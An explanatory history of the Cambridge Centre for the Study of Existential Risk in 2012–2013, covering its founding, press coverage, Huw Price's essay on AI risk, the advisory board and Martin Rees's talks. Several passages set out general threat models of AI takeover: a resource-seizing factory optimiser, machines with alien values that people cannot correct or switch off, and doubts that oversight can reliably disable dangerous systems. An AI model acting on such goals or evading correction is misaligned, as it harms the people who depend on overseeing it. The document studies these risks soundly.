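# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2013: its first year after launch

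## How the centre was announced and what existed at the end of 2012

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Its researchers study dangers that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects, mainly those from human technology, such as engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI). Its three founders were Huw Price, the university's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society and Master of Trinity College; and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build the internet phone service Skype. They announced their plan in November 2012, and news outlets around the world reported that Cambridge was to open a centre to study human extinction. The centre then had no employees and no long-term funding, and the founders spent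 2013 trying to establish it.

### A taxi in Copenhagen

In the summer of 2011, on his way to Cambridge to take up his chair, Price attended a conference in Copenhagen, where he happened to share a taxi to the dinner with Tallinn. Tallinn told him that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people that AI might be dangerous. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times, Price (2013) recalls that Tallinn put his own chance of dying in an AI accident as high as his chance of dying of heart disease or cancer. Price was familiar with the idea that AI could be a threat, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all someone who had made a career in software.

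Tallinn had his own reasons to welcome a philosopher's interest. In a later talk to AI researchers, he said that in 2007 or 2008 he had come across the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who argued that advanced AI would turn out badly by default. The two met for four hours in March 2009, and Tallinn came away thinking the argument was strong enough to take seriously. But Yudkowsky belonged to neither a university nor the AI industry, and almost nobody with influence was listening. Tallinn decided that the argument needed "reputational support", since many people judge a claim by who is making it. He had been lending it his own name with limited success, and a Cambridge professor could give it much more credibility.

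Price already knew Rees, whose book *Our Final Century* (2003) dealt with catastrophic risk, and thought he might help bring Rees and Tallinn together. *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) reports that Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, and that the three agreed to establish the centre when they met during his visit. Tallinn gave the lecture on 1 February 2012. *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012) reports that he described a series of agents that have controlled the Earth's future, each of which produced its own successor. Self-replicating genetic material was the first and human beings were the third. He said that technology was now replacing evolution as the main force, and that a machine with general intelligence would come soon after. He thought such a machine would most likely emerge by accident, from a bug in a program,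 and he wanted policy to guard against that. He said that nobody knew the probability, but that it was above zero and so deserved attention. That premise is weak by itself because almost anything has a probability above zero, so the argument has to rest on the size of the possible loss.

The founders differed on which risk worried them most. In a November 2012 comment on *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*, a post by the user betterthanwell (2012) on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers interested in AI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that Tallinn and Price were very concerned with AI, whereas Rees put biological risks first. Ó hÉigeartaigh was then project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research institute at Oxford. Rees had even offered bets that a biological disaster would kill about a million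 people in the coming years. On AI, he told an interviewer for WNYC Studios, the New York public radio producer, "I hope the runaway computer catastrophe is no probability, but I don't know." When the science website io9 asked him in 2012 which technology worried him most, he said it was too early to pick one threat over another. Hebden credits Rees's influence for the centre's early range of topics, which included synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering.

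### Two senses of "existential risk"

The centre took its key term from Bostrom (2002). *Existential Risks* classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A terminal risk is one that would kill its victims or do damage so lasting that they lose most of the life they had hoped for. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and their bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

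On this definition, a disaster can be existential without killing everyone, if the survivors can never again develop. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not count, however horrible, because the survivors could recover. The definition also uses subjective probability, so Bostrom counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people at the time feared that it would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have.

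CSER began with a narrower idea of existential risk. Price wrote that he and his co-founders meant, roughly, catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault", in that they arise from human technologies. He left out natural risks to the species, such as asteroids and volcanoes, because he said scientists already understand them fairly well and they are probably small by comparison. In their early texts, the founders also wrote of "extinction-level" risks, emphasising the end of the species and saying little about outcomes in which people survive with a ruined future.

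Nobody kept strictly to this line. io9 reported that Rees gave humanity about a 50 per cent chance of surviving until the next century. Asked whether he had changed those odds, he said they were about the same, and then described his worry as something that would "significantly set back civilization". A setback from which people recover is not an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense or in CSER's, so his figure should not be read as a forecast of extinction. Some years later, in interviews for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a definition for CSER that was close to Bostrom's and included lost potential. In the same series, Price also counted the loss of high-technology civilisation.

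### Good's intelligence explosion

When the University of Cambridge announced the plan, its press release began with a paper of 1965 by I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. (The press release places the paper in *New Scientist*. It appeared in the academic series *Advances in Computers*.) Good's argument is short:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person.
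2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and these could design better ones again.
4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

Writers on the subject often drop the condition that Good attached to the last step. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from Barrat's book about AI risk, includes his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat also points to the paper's opening sentence, where Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The university's press release kept the sentence about survival but dropped the condition, which makes Good look like an optimist whom later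 events had put in doubt, although he had seen the problem of control himself. Price told the Templeton interviewer about another passage, in which Good tries to estimate the economic value of an ultraintelligent machine. Good values the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion, uses that as his unit, and concludes that the machine would be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". Good's former assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

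Good's argument does not establish how fast machines would improve. Each machine might improve on the last by a great deal or by very little, and the gains might shrink as the design problems got harder. The "exponential increase" in the press release is the university's interpretation. The argument also does not show that a machine able to do all this can exist. Price and Tallinn argued separately for that possibility, pointing out that biology had already produced matter that thinks and fits inside a skull, which sets a fixed level for the complexity required. Computing power was doubling every two years, and they thought it irresponsible to assume that it would never reach that level. Their point about biology is hard to dispute, at least for anyone who thinks the brain is a physical system. The argument from computing power is weaker, because faster chips are not enough to work out how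 to write the program. Price and Tallinn stressed the uncertainty and took it as a reason for research.

Price compared humans with gorillas to explain why a cleverer machine could be dangerous. People have driven gorillas towards extinction without hostility, by shaping the environment to suit themselves. A machine could do the same to people while pursuing its own aims.

### From project page to front page

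The public record starts some months before the press release. A brief LessWrong notice, *New x-risk organization at Cambridge University*, had mentioned CSER by April 2012, if betterthanwell's dating is right. According to Hebden's article, Price dated the centre's existence, "at least online", from the launch of its website in June. The founders called their undertaking the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk and hoped it would produce the centre. The project aimed to direct a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources and reputation towards ensuring that humanity has a long-term future.

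The press release followed on Sunday 25 November 2012. It described three people who had "come together to propose a new centre", and did not say that the centre was open. The Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) also reported that the university planned to launch the centre the following year. Headline writers were less careful. Fox News announced that Cambridge was to open a center for "Terminator studies", after the films in which a computer network wages war on humanity. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator, although the story's second sentence lists biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change but not AI.

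The day after the press release, betterthanwell posted links to 16 news stories on LessWrong. Another reader, Manfred, went through them and counted:

| Among the 16 stories | Number |
|---|---|
| With a picture from the Terminator films | 8 |
| Mentioning Terminator in the text | 11 |
| With no Terminator picture, and no HAL or Arnold Schwarzenegger in the text | 1 |

(HAL is the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.) The only exception was *New Scientist*, where Coghlan (2012), in *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, listed escaped robots alongside nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change. Sixteen stories are a small and informal sample, as Google News was listing 119 sources at the time. But *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, collected headlines that look much the same. One of them, "You're more likely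 to die from robots than cancer", repeats Tallinn's remark from the taxi but omits the press release's qualification that he felt this "in his pessimistic moments".

The press release helps explain why journalists focused on robots. Most of it is about AI, and it quotes Price throughout but never quotes Rees. It mentions biotechnology, Rees's main worry, only in passing.

This was awkward for the founders, because respectability was much of what they wanted. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), the Inquirer's version of the wire story, quotes Price as saying that the subject "tends to be regarded as a flakey concern". He had also told reporters that he wanted to push it forward among respectable scientists. Rees answered the "Terminator studies" label in a short *Guardian* piece whose headline used the joke. One LessWrong reader observed that the text contained no science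 fiction, explained existential risk clearly and focused more on dangers other than AI, and wondered whether the founders disagreed with one another.

Rees discussed the coverage on WNYC with Brooke Gladstone, who admitted that news organisations pay attention to the scale of a possible disaster and hardly at all to its likelihood. Rees agreed, and argued that this was a reason to have the centre, since the risks that make the best stories may be the least probable and somebody with academic training should work out which ones are serious. He also said he had been amazed by the "generally positive response". Ó hÉigeartaigh called the publicity a deliberate and well-orchestrated "media splash". He regretted an article in the *Sunday Times*, but thought it was good that the term "existential risk" was getting out at all. betterthanwell remarked that neither FHI nor the Singularity Institute,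 Yudkowsky's organisation, often got this much attention.

### Behind the announcement

betterthanwell had also noticed that CSER did not seem to have published anything. Ó hÉigeartaigh's reply was that it did not yet exist "in a practical sense". The founders had founded it, but it employed nobody and was still gathering seed funding, the first money an organisation needs to set itself up. He wrote as a friendly outsider with no official part in the centre, though he was in touch with the people behind it. Hebden's article has him joining in November 2012, but his own comment from that month is the better evidence.

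Rees also said on WNYC that the founders were "just getting up steam". They hoped to raise enough for a research centre where people could spend a substantial part of their time on these questions, which would otherwise fall to "a few professors like myself". The field was so small that even a modest centre would have made a large difference. Bostrom told io9 that the Cambridge project, if it came off properly, might increase humanity's total effort on securing its long-term future by perhaps a fifth.

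The LessWrong notice from the spring had said that the centre's output would depend "hugely on who they pick to run the thing", but the founders had not picked anyone by the end of the year. The December 2012 version of the project's web page, *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, lists the three founders and 23 advisers, including Stephen Hawking. It offers a mailing list and says that the founders are developing a prospectus for the centre and "seeking sources of funding". The first substantial sum came from Tallinn himself, which Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* puts at close to $200,000.

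## The argument of Huw Price's New York Times essay

While the founders were still looking for money, Price made the case for worrying about AI to a general readership. He opens his New York Times essay of 27 January 2013 with the taxi ride in Copenhagen, but spends most of it arguing that humans are nearing the point at which intelligence "escapes the constraints of biology", and that nobody has compelling grounds for confidence that people will come through the change "in reasonable shape". The second claim needs its own support, because machines could surpass people without harming them, but Price gives it much less than the first.

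Price had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi, and he added that Tallinn was not always that gloomy himself. He also claimed no great expertise. A Cambridge zoologist had told him that AI risk seemed far-fetched next to designer bacteria, then admitted to being no expert and remarked that in many areas even experts do little better than chance. Price gave no probability or date for a disaster.

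### The three propositions

Price sums up his reasoning in three propositions:

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are highly contingent. They result from biological constraints and accidents.
2. People depend on this intelligence all the same. It is more or less what they are, and it accounts for their success as a species.
3. Technology is likely to get round the biological constraints, either by altering human minds or by producing machines with comparable abilities.

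Price's claim about contingency rests on the severe limits under which the brain evolved. It has to pass through a birth canal, survive in a body that moves around a dangerous world, and run on something like 1,000 calories a day. It also had to evolve by mutation and selection within some tens of millions of years, starting from the animals that existed at the time. A designer of machines faces none of these limits. A computer can fill a warehouse and draw as much power as its owner will pay for. Price therefore sees no particular reason to think that human intelligence is the most that matter can achieve, although he concedes that biology might have hit some fundamental maximum.

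To show why this matters, he compares human intelligence to Mount Fuji. People have lived on this mountain for hundreds of generations. Its height stands for how intelligent they are, and explains why they dominate the country around it. Its shape stands for the kind of mind they have, which is tied to their sense of who they are. Neither has changed much in many thousands of years. Technology might now reshape the mountain or raise new ones, which may be higher and may have shapes nobody can yet imagine.

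When Price introduces the claim about technology, he speaks of machines that may do what the brain does "very much faster, and very much better", but in his summary he credits them only with "comparable capabilities". The existence of the brain supports the weaker claim, while the stronger one depends on contingency, the idea that evolution stopped where it did because of limits that engineers can ignore.

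### Replies to the sceptics

Price recognises that the claim about technology is the one his readers are most likely to reject, and he spends much of the essay defending it.

Some critics object that nobody knows what intelligence is, but Price tells them to ask what it does. Humans stand out because they control their environment much better than other species do, and the question is whether machines might one day control it better still. He thinks it would be a weak objection to say that "control" is also vague, since machines already drive cars.

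This answers the objection, but it makes the claim harder to support. If intelligence means solving problems, there is plenty of evidence that machines have it, but someone must still explain why a good problem-solver would take charge of anything. Defining intelligence as control over the environment leaves little need for that explanation, because people are plainly in some danger if they share a planet with something that controls it better than they do. But there is much less evidence of machines with that kind of control. Self-driving cars are not a good example, because people maintain the roads and choose the destinations.

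Other critics believe that minds differ from computers in some fundamental way. Price grants this for the sake of argument, but asks why a computer would need to write philosophy or appreciate the sublime in order to control the Earth more effectively than people do. He takes an example from those who worry about "dumb optimizers", machines with simple goals. An automated factory with the goal of producing IKEA furniture works out that it could produce vastly more by taking over resources that people need to live, and does so.

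Calling the factory "dumb" raises a difficulty, because it would have to understand power grids, supply chains and the people trying to stop it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar objection to the argument as Good and Bostrom put it. They distinguish general intelligence, which is the human kind, from instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding the means to a given goal. A chess program has superhuman instrumental intelligence but no information about anything outside the game, and they ask how it could ever act outside the game and threaten humanity. A machine with general intelligence could do so, but it could presumably also reflect on its goals, as people do, and drop the absurd ones. On their account, the argument needs general intelligence to put the machine beyond human control and instrumental intelligence to keep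 its goals fixed, and it cannot assume both.

That is a good objection to the furniture factory as Price describes it, though I would not call it decisive.

A machine might be able to reflect on its goals and still keep them, since its standards for judging goals need not resemble human ones. Müller and Cannon reply that people do sometimes revise their goals and act on the new ones. This shows that revision is possible, but not that a machine would revise its goals in ways that benefit people. Müller and Cannon also accept that a merely instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

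Price also gives a more direct answer to those who doubt that machines can match the brain. One half of it, which he calls "the blow to the head", extends the argument that he and Tallinn drew from the brain. He argues that the brain's tricks can be inspected, and that anyone who understood them would know how to copy them, at least in principle. He admits that the task may be beyond people for the foreseeable future, but asks whether his readers would bet their grandchildren on that.

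Dechter (2013), an AI researcher, singled out this passage within days in *Is AI scary?* and wrote that he was "not remotely worried". He thought that toiling for many months on an AI algorithm with an evolutionary element had made his pessimism an informed one. (He noted that Price would call it optimism, since a researcher who expects AI to fail has less to fear from it.) Months of frustration are evidence that the work is hard, which Price had already accepted, but they are poor evidence that no one will succeed.

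Clark (2013), in *Super-A.I.s Won't Rule The World (Unless They Get Culture First)*, gives a more serious reason for doubt, though he was not answering Price. Clark, a philosopher of cognition, argues that human understanding does not come from the brain alone. Over many generations, people have built schooling, structured play, art and science, and fitted them to the biases of human brains. Each new mind develops within these practices. If the psychologist Cecilia Heyes is right, he adds, even many of the abilities people use to learn from their culture are cultural inventions. A perfect copy of the brain might then be equivalent to a newborn, and would still need to be raised in a culture.

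Price acknowledges in a parenthesis that cultural inheritance may play a role, but his argument assumes that intelligence comes mostly from the brain. Clark's point suggests that the project would take longer, not that it is impossible. Clark himself claimed only that nothing in the machines' world yet offered them such a ladder.

The other half of Price's answer is "the blow from below". He asks his opponents how far AI could get, whether to the level of fish or of early mammals. Whatever limit they choose, they have to say what biology does next that no machine could do, and Price has no idea what a plausible answer would be. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that machine intelligence is impossible, but someone who only doubts that engineers will achieve it soon doesn't have to name a limit.

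By late 2026 the claim about technology looks much stronger than it did when Price wrote. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it out so that a computer can check every step. The objection from AI's poor record no longer holds after results like these. The evidence on the blow from below is more mixed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers.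 Animals could see long before any of them could do mathematics, so the models are least reliable at something low on Price's mountain. But machines can take this step, because the same five models scored 100 per cent when one success in several tries was enough. Models even do better than people on some spatial judgements. In *FlowBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6 per cent on questions about real scenes that depended on a distance threshold, against 71.3 per cent for people, although the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions. None of these results settles whether people would survive machines that surpassed them in general.

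### From surpassing people to endangering them

The contingency of human intelligence, the power of technology, and the blows to the head and from below all support the claim that machines may surpass people. Price bases the further claim, that people may not survive this, mainly on the proposition that human success depends on human intelligence. Throughout recorded history, people have been the cleverest creatures around, and their minds have hardly changed. He says that this, more than anything else, has made life "business as usual". If technology changes it, the long record of human survival is no longer much of a guide. This takes away the reason many people would give for expecting things to turn out all right, so the argument is more than an appeal to ignorance.

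A change without precedent could still go well, so it is not in itself a reason to expect harm, and the outcomes that Price lists are not all alarming. Superior machines might take control, with or without surviving humans. People might extend their own minds with technology, or become something entirely posthuman that thinks of itself as descended from them. Price says it is not clear who "we" would be in such a future. He does not say which of these outcomes would count as survival, which is a real gap in an argument about survival.

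Price addresses the uncertainty with an analogy he credits to Tallinn. Wearing a seat belt makes sense even though an accident is unlikely and the belt might not help, or might occasionally make things worse. Price says many people still don't wear one in taxis because they are optimistic, feel that caution isn't cool or, if they are English, worry about hurting the driver's feelings. He thinks catastrophic risk may have a similar image problem. He ends by comparing humanity to a fast vehicle steered by a very large and badly organised committee, with all the children in the back.

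The seat-belt analogy suits an easy, well-understood precaution. Engineers have tested seat belts, and insurers know how often cars crash. In 2013 nobody knew how likely an AI disaster was, or what would protect against one. So the analogy supports roughly what Price asked for, an organisation of gifted people who would try to "shift some probability from the bad side to the good". It would be a poor argument for a large sacrifice, such as giving up AI research.

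Ten years later, Price (2023) generalized this reasoning in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms treat suspected heart attacks this way, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing a real one. Price concluded that the burden of proof lies with those who want to set aside existential risk from AI. He used commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

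That is a demanding standard. If someone gives even odds that machines will surpass people and wants the total risk of disaster to be below one in 10 million, the chance of disaster once machines have surpassed people must be below one in 5 million. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about an unprecedented event.

If the rule is right, a lack of grounds for confidence is enough reason to take the risk seriously. But the rule also covers many other imaginable disasters and does not settle how to divide money and attention among them, so singling out AI requires a further reason. In 2023 Price could cite expert opinion, since many leading AI scientists had by then joined the warnings, and he advised readers to listen to experts about novel risks. In 2013 he had repeated the zoologist's remark that experts often do little better than chance.

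Price gave a more specific reason at the time in the Cambridge alumni magazine, though not in the essay. He said that an AI, particularly one that arose by accident, would probably not share human values, because these are "the product of millions of years of evolution in social settings". This extends the point about contingency from what human minds can do to what they care about. Baron (2013) found the remark striking and examined it that March in *Artificial intelligence and values*, a post on his philosophical blog. He imagined a machine that always does whatever would minimise entropy on Earth, dumping the extra disorder in outer space. Such a machine could make decisions well by a rule that has little to do with what is good.

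Baron then asked how people would correct a machine with unacceptable values. Overriding its bad decisions one by one would fail in situations that nobody had anticipated. People might be unable to make a deeper repair if the software had evolved by itself, like a neural network, and its values had become tangled up with the way it made decisions. They might also be unable to switch it off if they relied on it for food and clean water. The essay lacks these steps, which explain why a capable machine might do harm and why people might fail to stop it.

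A later paper makes it easier to see how much the essay leaves out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, separate the claim that AI will become extremely powerful from the claim that it will then destroy humanity, and describe four ways in which people might survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
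- People reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

Price's replies to the sceptics deal almost entirely with scientific barriers. He does not discuss a ban, and apart from the furniture factory he says little about machines' goals or people's ability to stop them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also place the burden of proof on the sceptic, but they argue against each route to survival. They expect powerful systems to conflict with people over scarce resources and over human plans to control them, and they doubt that oversight can ever be reliable enough. They therefore give a sceptic many more individual reasons to dispute than Price does.

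### The reaction on LessWrong

Two readers of LessWrong separately posted links to the essay, and both said that it contained nothing new for the forum. They were interested because a mainstream newspaper had published a discussion of AI risk without science fiction in it. Another reader thought it far better than almost every similar article, because Price understood that an AI could be dangerous without being malicious. The essay was a real change from the coverage of the previous November, which had used Terminator pictures. The IKEA factory also amused the forum's readers, whose standard example of a dumb optimiser was a machine that makes paperclips.

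Several readers commented on Price's refusal to define intelligence. One approved and pointed out that the philosopher David Chalmers had already shown how to state the argument without the word. The argument then requires a capacity that can amplify itself, machines that have more of it than people do, and a link between it and things people care about.

Readers were much less happy with the comments under the essay on the newspaper's own site, which they thought missed the point. One urged the others to post replies there, arguing that this was how public opinion took shape. These readers were judging the comments by how far they agreed with their own views, but their complaint suggests that Price had not persuaded many of the people who commented there.

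## The advisory board and the founders' public appearances

The founders recruited an advisory board of scholars and business people to give the subject the "reputational support" that Tallinn thought it needed. Board members advised the centre and let it use their names, but did not work for it. In 2013 the centre's public presence consisted mostly of this board and the founders' writing and talks.

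### Who joined the board, and when

The founders had eight advisers when their website went up in June 2012. Later that year io9 called the board a "preliminary list" and named five members from outside Cambridge: Bostrom, Chalmers, the geneticist George Church, the physicist Max Tegmark and the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener.

The web page on which Price and colleagues list 23 advisers is dated December 2012, but some of the names may have been added later. The list comes from a copy posted on 7 July 2013 by a Californian blogger, unconnected with the centre, who campaigned against "chemtrails", the supposed secret spraying of chemicals from aircraft. A newspaper quoted the same wording from the centre's website that September, so the text at least seems to be genuine. A user of a flu forum copied a shorter list in the thread *Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, with 14 of the 23 names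 and without Hawking's. This list probably shows the board at an earlier stage.

Of the 23 advisers, the page lists 13 under Cambridge and 10 as external. Sorted by the posts it gives for them, they came from these fields:

| Field | Advisers at Cambridge | Advisers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | Tim Crane, Jane Heal | Nick Bostrom, David Chalmers |
| Computing, robotics and cognitive science | Sean Holden | Margaret Boden, Dana Scott, Murray Shanahan |
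| Physics | Stephen Hawking, Adrian Kent | Max Tegmark |
| Biology | William Sutherland | George Church, Robert May |
| Economics | Partha Dasgupta | Doyne Farmer |
| Environmental policy and law | Susan Owens | Jonathan Wiener |
| Science policy | David Cleevely, Robert Doubleday | |
| Public understanding of risk | David Spiegelhalter | |
| Business and alumni relations | Hermann Hauser, Adrian Weller | |

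The board was strong in philosophy and subjects close to AI. Judging by their job titles, none of the advisers was a climate scientist or a nuclear weapons specialist.

News that Hawking had joined the advisory board came on 8 January 2013, his 71st birthday. Vice's *Stephen Hawking Is Taking on the Robot Apocalypse* took the story from the business magazine Fast Company. If the December date on the web page applies to the board members' names as well as the text, he had agreed to join some weeks earlier.

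Three other well-known advisers are missing from the July 2013 list. CSER announced two of them together, in an undated notice: Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, and Peter Singer, the Princeton bioethicist. Moss (2014), writing for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, named Russell as a board member on 6 May 2014, so the two men joined between July 2013 and May 2014. Press reports from September 2013 and March 2014 that name the board's most eminent members mention neither man, which suggests, but does not prove, that they joined in the spring of 2014. The third was Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla. The University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014) listed him as an adviser by 1 September 2014, and CSER wrote that October that he had joined "several months ago", so he joined in 2014.

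The board may not have grown at all between July 2013 and March 2014, when Whitehead, in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*, reported that 26 scientists had signed on to support the centre. That could mean three new advisers, but 23 advisers and three founders also make 26. (Either way, they were not all scientists.)

### What the board was for

Price told Hebden in 2015 that the founders had deliberately favoured extremely well-respected people for the board, "to counter any perception of flakiness that these risks can have". This helps explain the choice of Hawking. His field, cosmology, has little to do with engineered viruses or AI, but he was probably the most famous scientist alive.

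The founders also wanted influence. Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at FHI, interviewed Ó hÉigeartaigh about both institutes in April 2014. According to *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* (Beckstead, 2014), the centre had to be "powerful" academically and politically if its research was to change policy. Recruiting influential people to its boards was part of its second priority, after raising money. Beckstead asked whether CSER needed to get going if it wanted "all the cool people" to stay associated with it. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that it did, but that these people knew the work would take time, and that workshops and lectures should help in the meantime. The centre was in effect relying on its advisers' reputations. They risked little by being listed on its website, but the association would become embarrassing if no work followed.

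The centre employed nobody in January 2013, and all three founders had other full-time jobs. Its research programmes had still not begun when Beckstead spoke to Ó hÉigeartaigh fifteen months later. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden it was a misconception that a university "just gives you money" for setting up a centre with famous people. Journalists nonetheless imagined a much more established organisation. Grist's *My friends and I will save the world from threats* joked that readers could now feel safer from killer robots. Vice called the people at the project "full time doomsday worriers" and expected Hawking to devote some of his "brain-space" to preventing the robot apocalypse.

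### What the names show about expert agreement

The list of 23 eminent advisers shows that these people thought the subject deserved study and were willing to be seen supporting it. Their public support mattered because the founders' complaint was that respectable scientists avoided the subject. The list does not show whether the advisers agreed about the danger, how likely any of them thought a disaster was, or which disaster they had in mind.

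The founders also chose whom to ask, and nobody published a list of people who had refused. The advisers' opinions were not all independent of one another. A reader commenting on *New x-risk organization at Cambridge University*, the LessWrong notice from 2012, admired Bostrom but was a little worried to see him involved. The reader argued that if the same few people sat on every existential-risk body, nobody would correct their shared biases. For example, they might all stay too close to the first estimate they had heard, or overrate the dangers that came most easily to mind.

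Advisers who spoke about particular risks focused on different ones. Spiegelhalter, the Cambridge professor of risk, told reporters in September 2013 that efficient modern economies no longer stockpile food. If the supply failed, he said, food would run out and riots would begin after about 48 hours. Such a crisis would be terrible, but it would fall far short of human extinction. On AI, Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that some leading developers expected human-level machines within 30 to 40 years, while others thought they might take as long as 300. He found it fascinating that "the really top experts disagree so much".

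A signed statement is much better evidence of agreement, because it commits the signers to something specific. Moss reported that in the spring of 2014 Hawking, Tegmark and Russell joined the Nobel-winning physicist Frank Wilczek in calling for more research on the possible risks of AI. Even this shows only that three members of the board agreed that the question needed work, and the other advisers did not sign.

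### Rees makes the public case

Rees put the founders' case to scientists in *Denial of Catastrophic Risks*, an editorial published in *Science* on 8 March 2013. He argues that people in rich countries worry too much about small hazards, such as plane crashes and traces of carcinogens in food, and too little about events that have never happened but would devastate the world if they happened once. He admits that some of the scenarios may be science fiction. He cites the financial crisis of 2008 as an example of a disaster that arrived unannounced. The comparison is fair as far as surprise goes, but the crisis was far smaller than the disasters he was warning about, and economies had been through banking crises before. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, opened its first news summary that spring with the editorial, followed by a profile of CSER in *Foreign Policy*.

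Rees reached a wider audience on 12 September, when he spoke at the British Science Festival in Newcastle. The Conversation's *Astronomer Royal on science, environment and the future* is a transcript of the speech. Most of it is about other subjects, including planets around distant stars, population growth and nuclear power, and very little of it is about AI. Rees mentions the idea that intelligent machines will "take over" within 50 years and asks whether people should worry about a network of computers that develops a mind of its own, but he does not answer the question.

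He was more definite about two other dangers. The first was the world's dependence on networks such as power grids, air traffic control, international finance and just-in-time delivery, where a rare breakdown could cascade through the whole system. The second was the growing power of individuals and small groups. Advances in synthetic biology would increase the risk of "bioerror" and bioterror, and researchers had already shown it was surprisingly easy to make a flu virus both virulent and transmissible. He said the global village would have its village idiots, and their idiocies could have global range. He thought such a world would need more intrusion and less privacy.

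Rees then addressed the objection that societies have survived storms, earthquakes and plagues for thousands of years. He said that the new threats are recent and come from people, so past survival is little guide to them. Price had used the same reasoning about AI in January. The argument is stronger for synthetic biology than for network failures, because people have decades of experience with blackouts and financial crashes.

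Rees also described the centre's plans in the speech. He said that he and his colleagues in Cambridge planned, with others at Oxford and elsewhere, to start a research programme that would "compile a more complete register of these existential risks" and work out how to improve resilience against the more credible ones. He explained the use of a register in *The overlooked risks that threaten our world*, an interview for the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2014. A danger is easier to spot and prevent if people have already imagined it. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, he said, hardly anyone had thought about people flying planes into buildings, so nobody recognised the warning when a student behaved suspiciously at a flying school.

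This is a sensible reason to write the dangers down, but a list achieves little by itself, since someone at the flying school would have had to know what was on it. A longer list would also make more ordinary events look like warnings, so the hard part of the plan was deciding which risks were credible.

Newspapers seized on the list. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking's on the team* reported that some of Britain's finest minds were already drawing up a "doomsday list", although Rees had spoken only of a plan to begin. Further down, the article described the centre as "so far a loose coalition of scholars". Rees told the paper that the project was "still embryonic" and that he hoped to announce major funding and a more detailed research programme before the end of the year. *Killer robots and crippling cyber attacks* (2013), another press report of the speech, called the group "an improbable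 group of superheroes" and ran under a headline about how the world would end "according to super brains such as Stephen Hawking". Hawking's name had drawn attention to the centre, as the founders intended, but he had not given the speech, and the headline attributed other people's predictions to him.

### Whose risks count

Within weeks of the press release, and some nine months before the Newcastle speech, the science writer Brooks criticised the centre's focus in the *New Statesman*. *Waiting for the end of the world* (Brooks, 2012) says that projects like the one in Cambridge talk about humanity but tend to study events that would mainly hurt rich western societies. A nuclear strike is most likely to hit the capital of a developed country, and losing electricity is most dangerous where people depend on heating or air conditioning. Climate change, by contrast, threatens poor countries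 that did little to cause it. Brooks imagined a "Tuvalu Project for Existential Risk", named after the low-lying Pacific state, whose islanders might decide that a small nuclear war among the major civilisations would solve their most pressing problem.

Brooks also thought natural disasters were much scarier than the human-made ones on the founders' list. He expected a catastrophic supervolcano within the next 100,000 years and an asteroid impact of global significance about twice in a million years. Those rates, roughly 0.1 and 0.02 per cent per century, do little to support his view and fit Price's view that natural risks are comparatively small.

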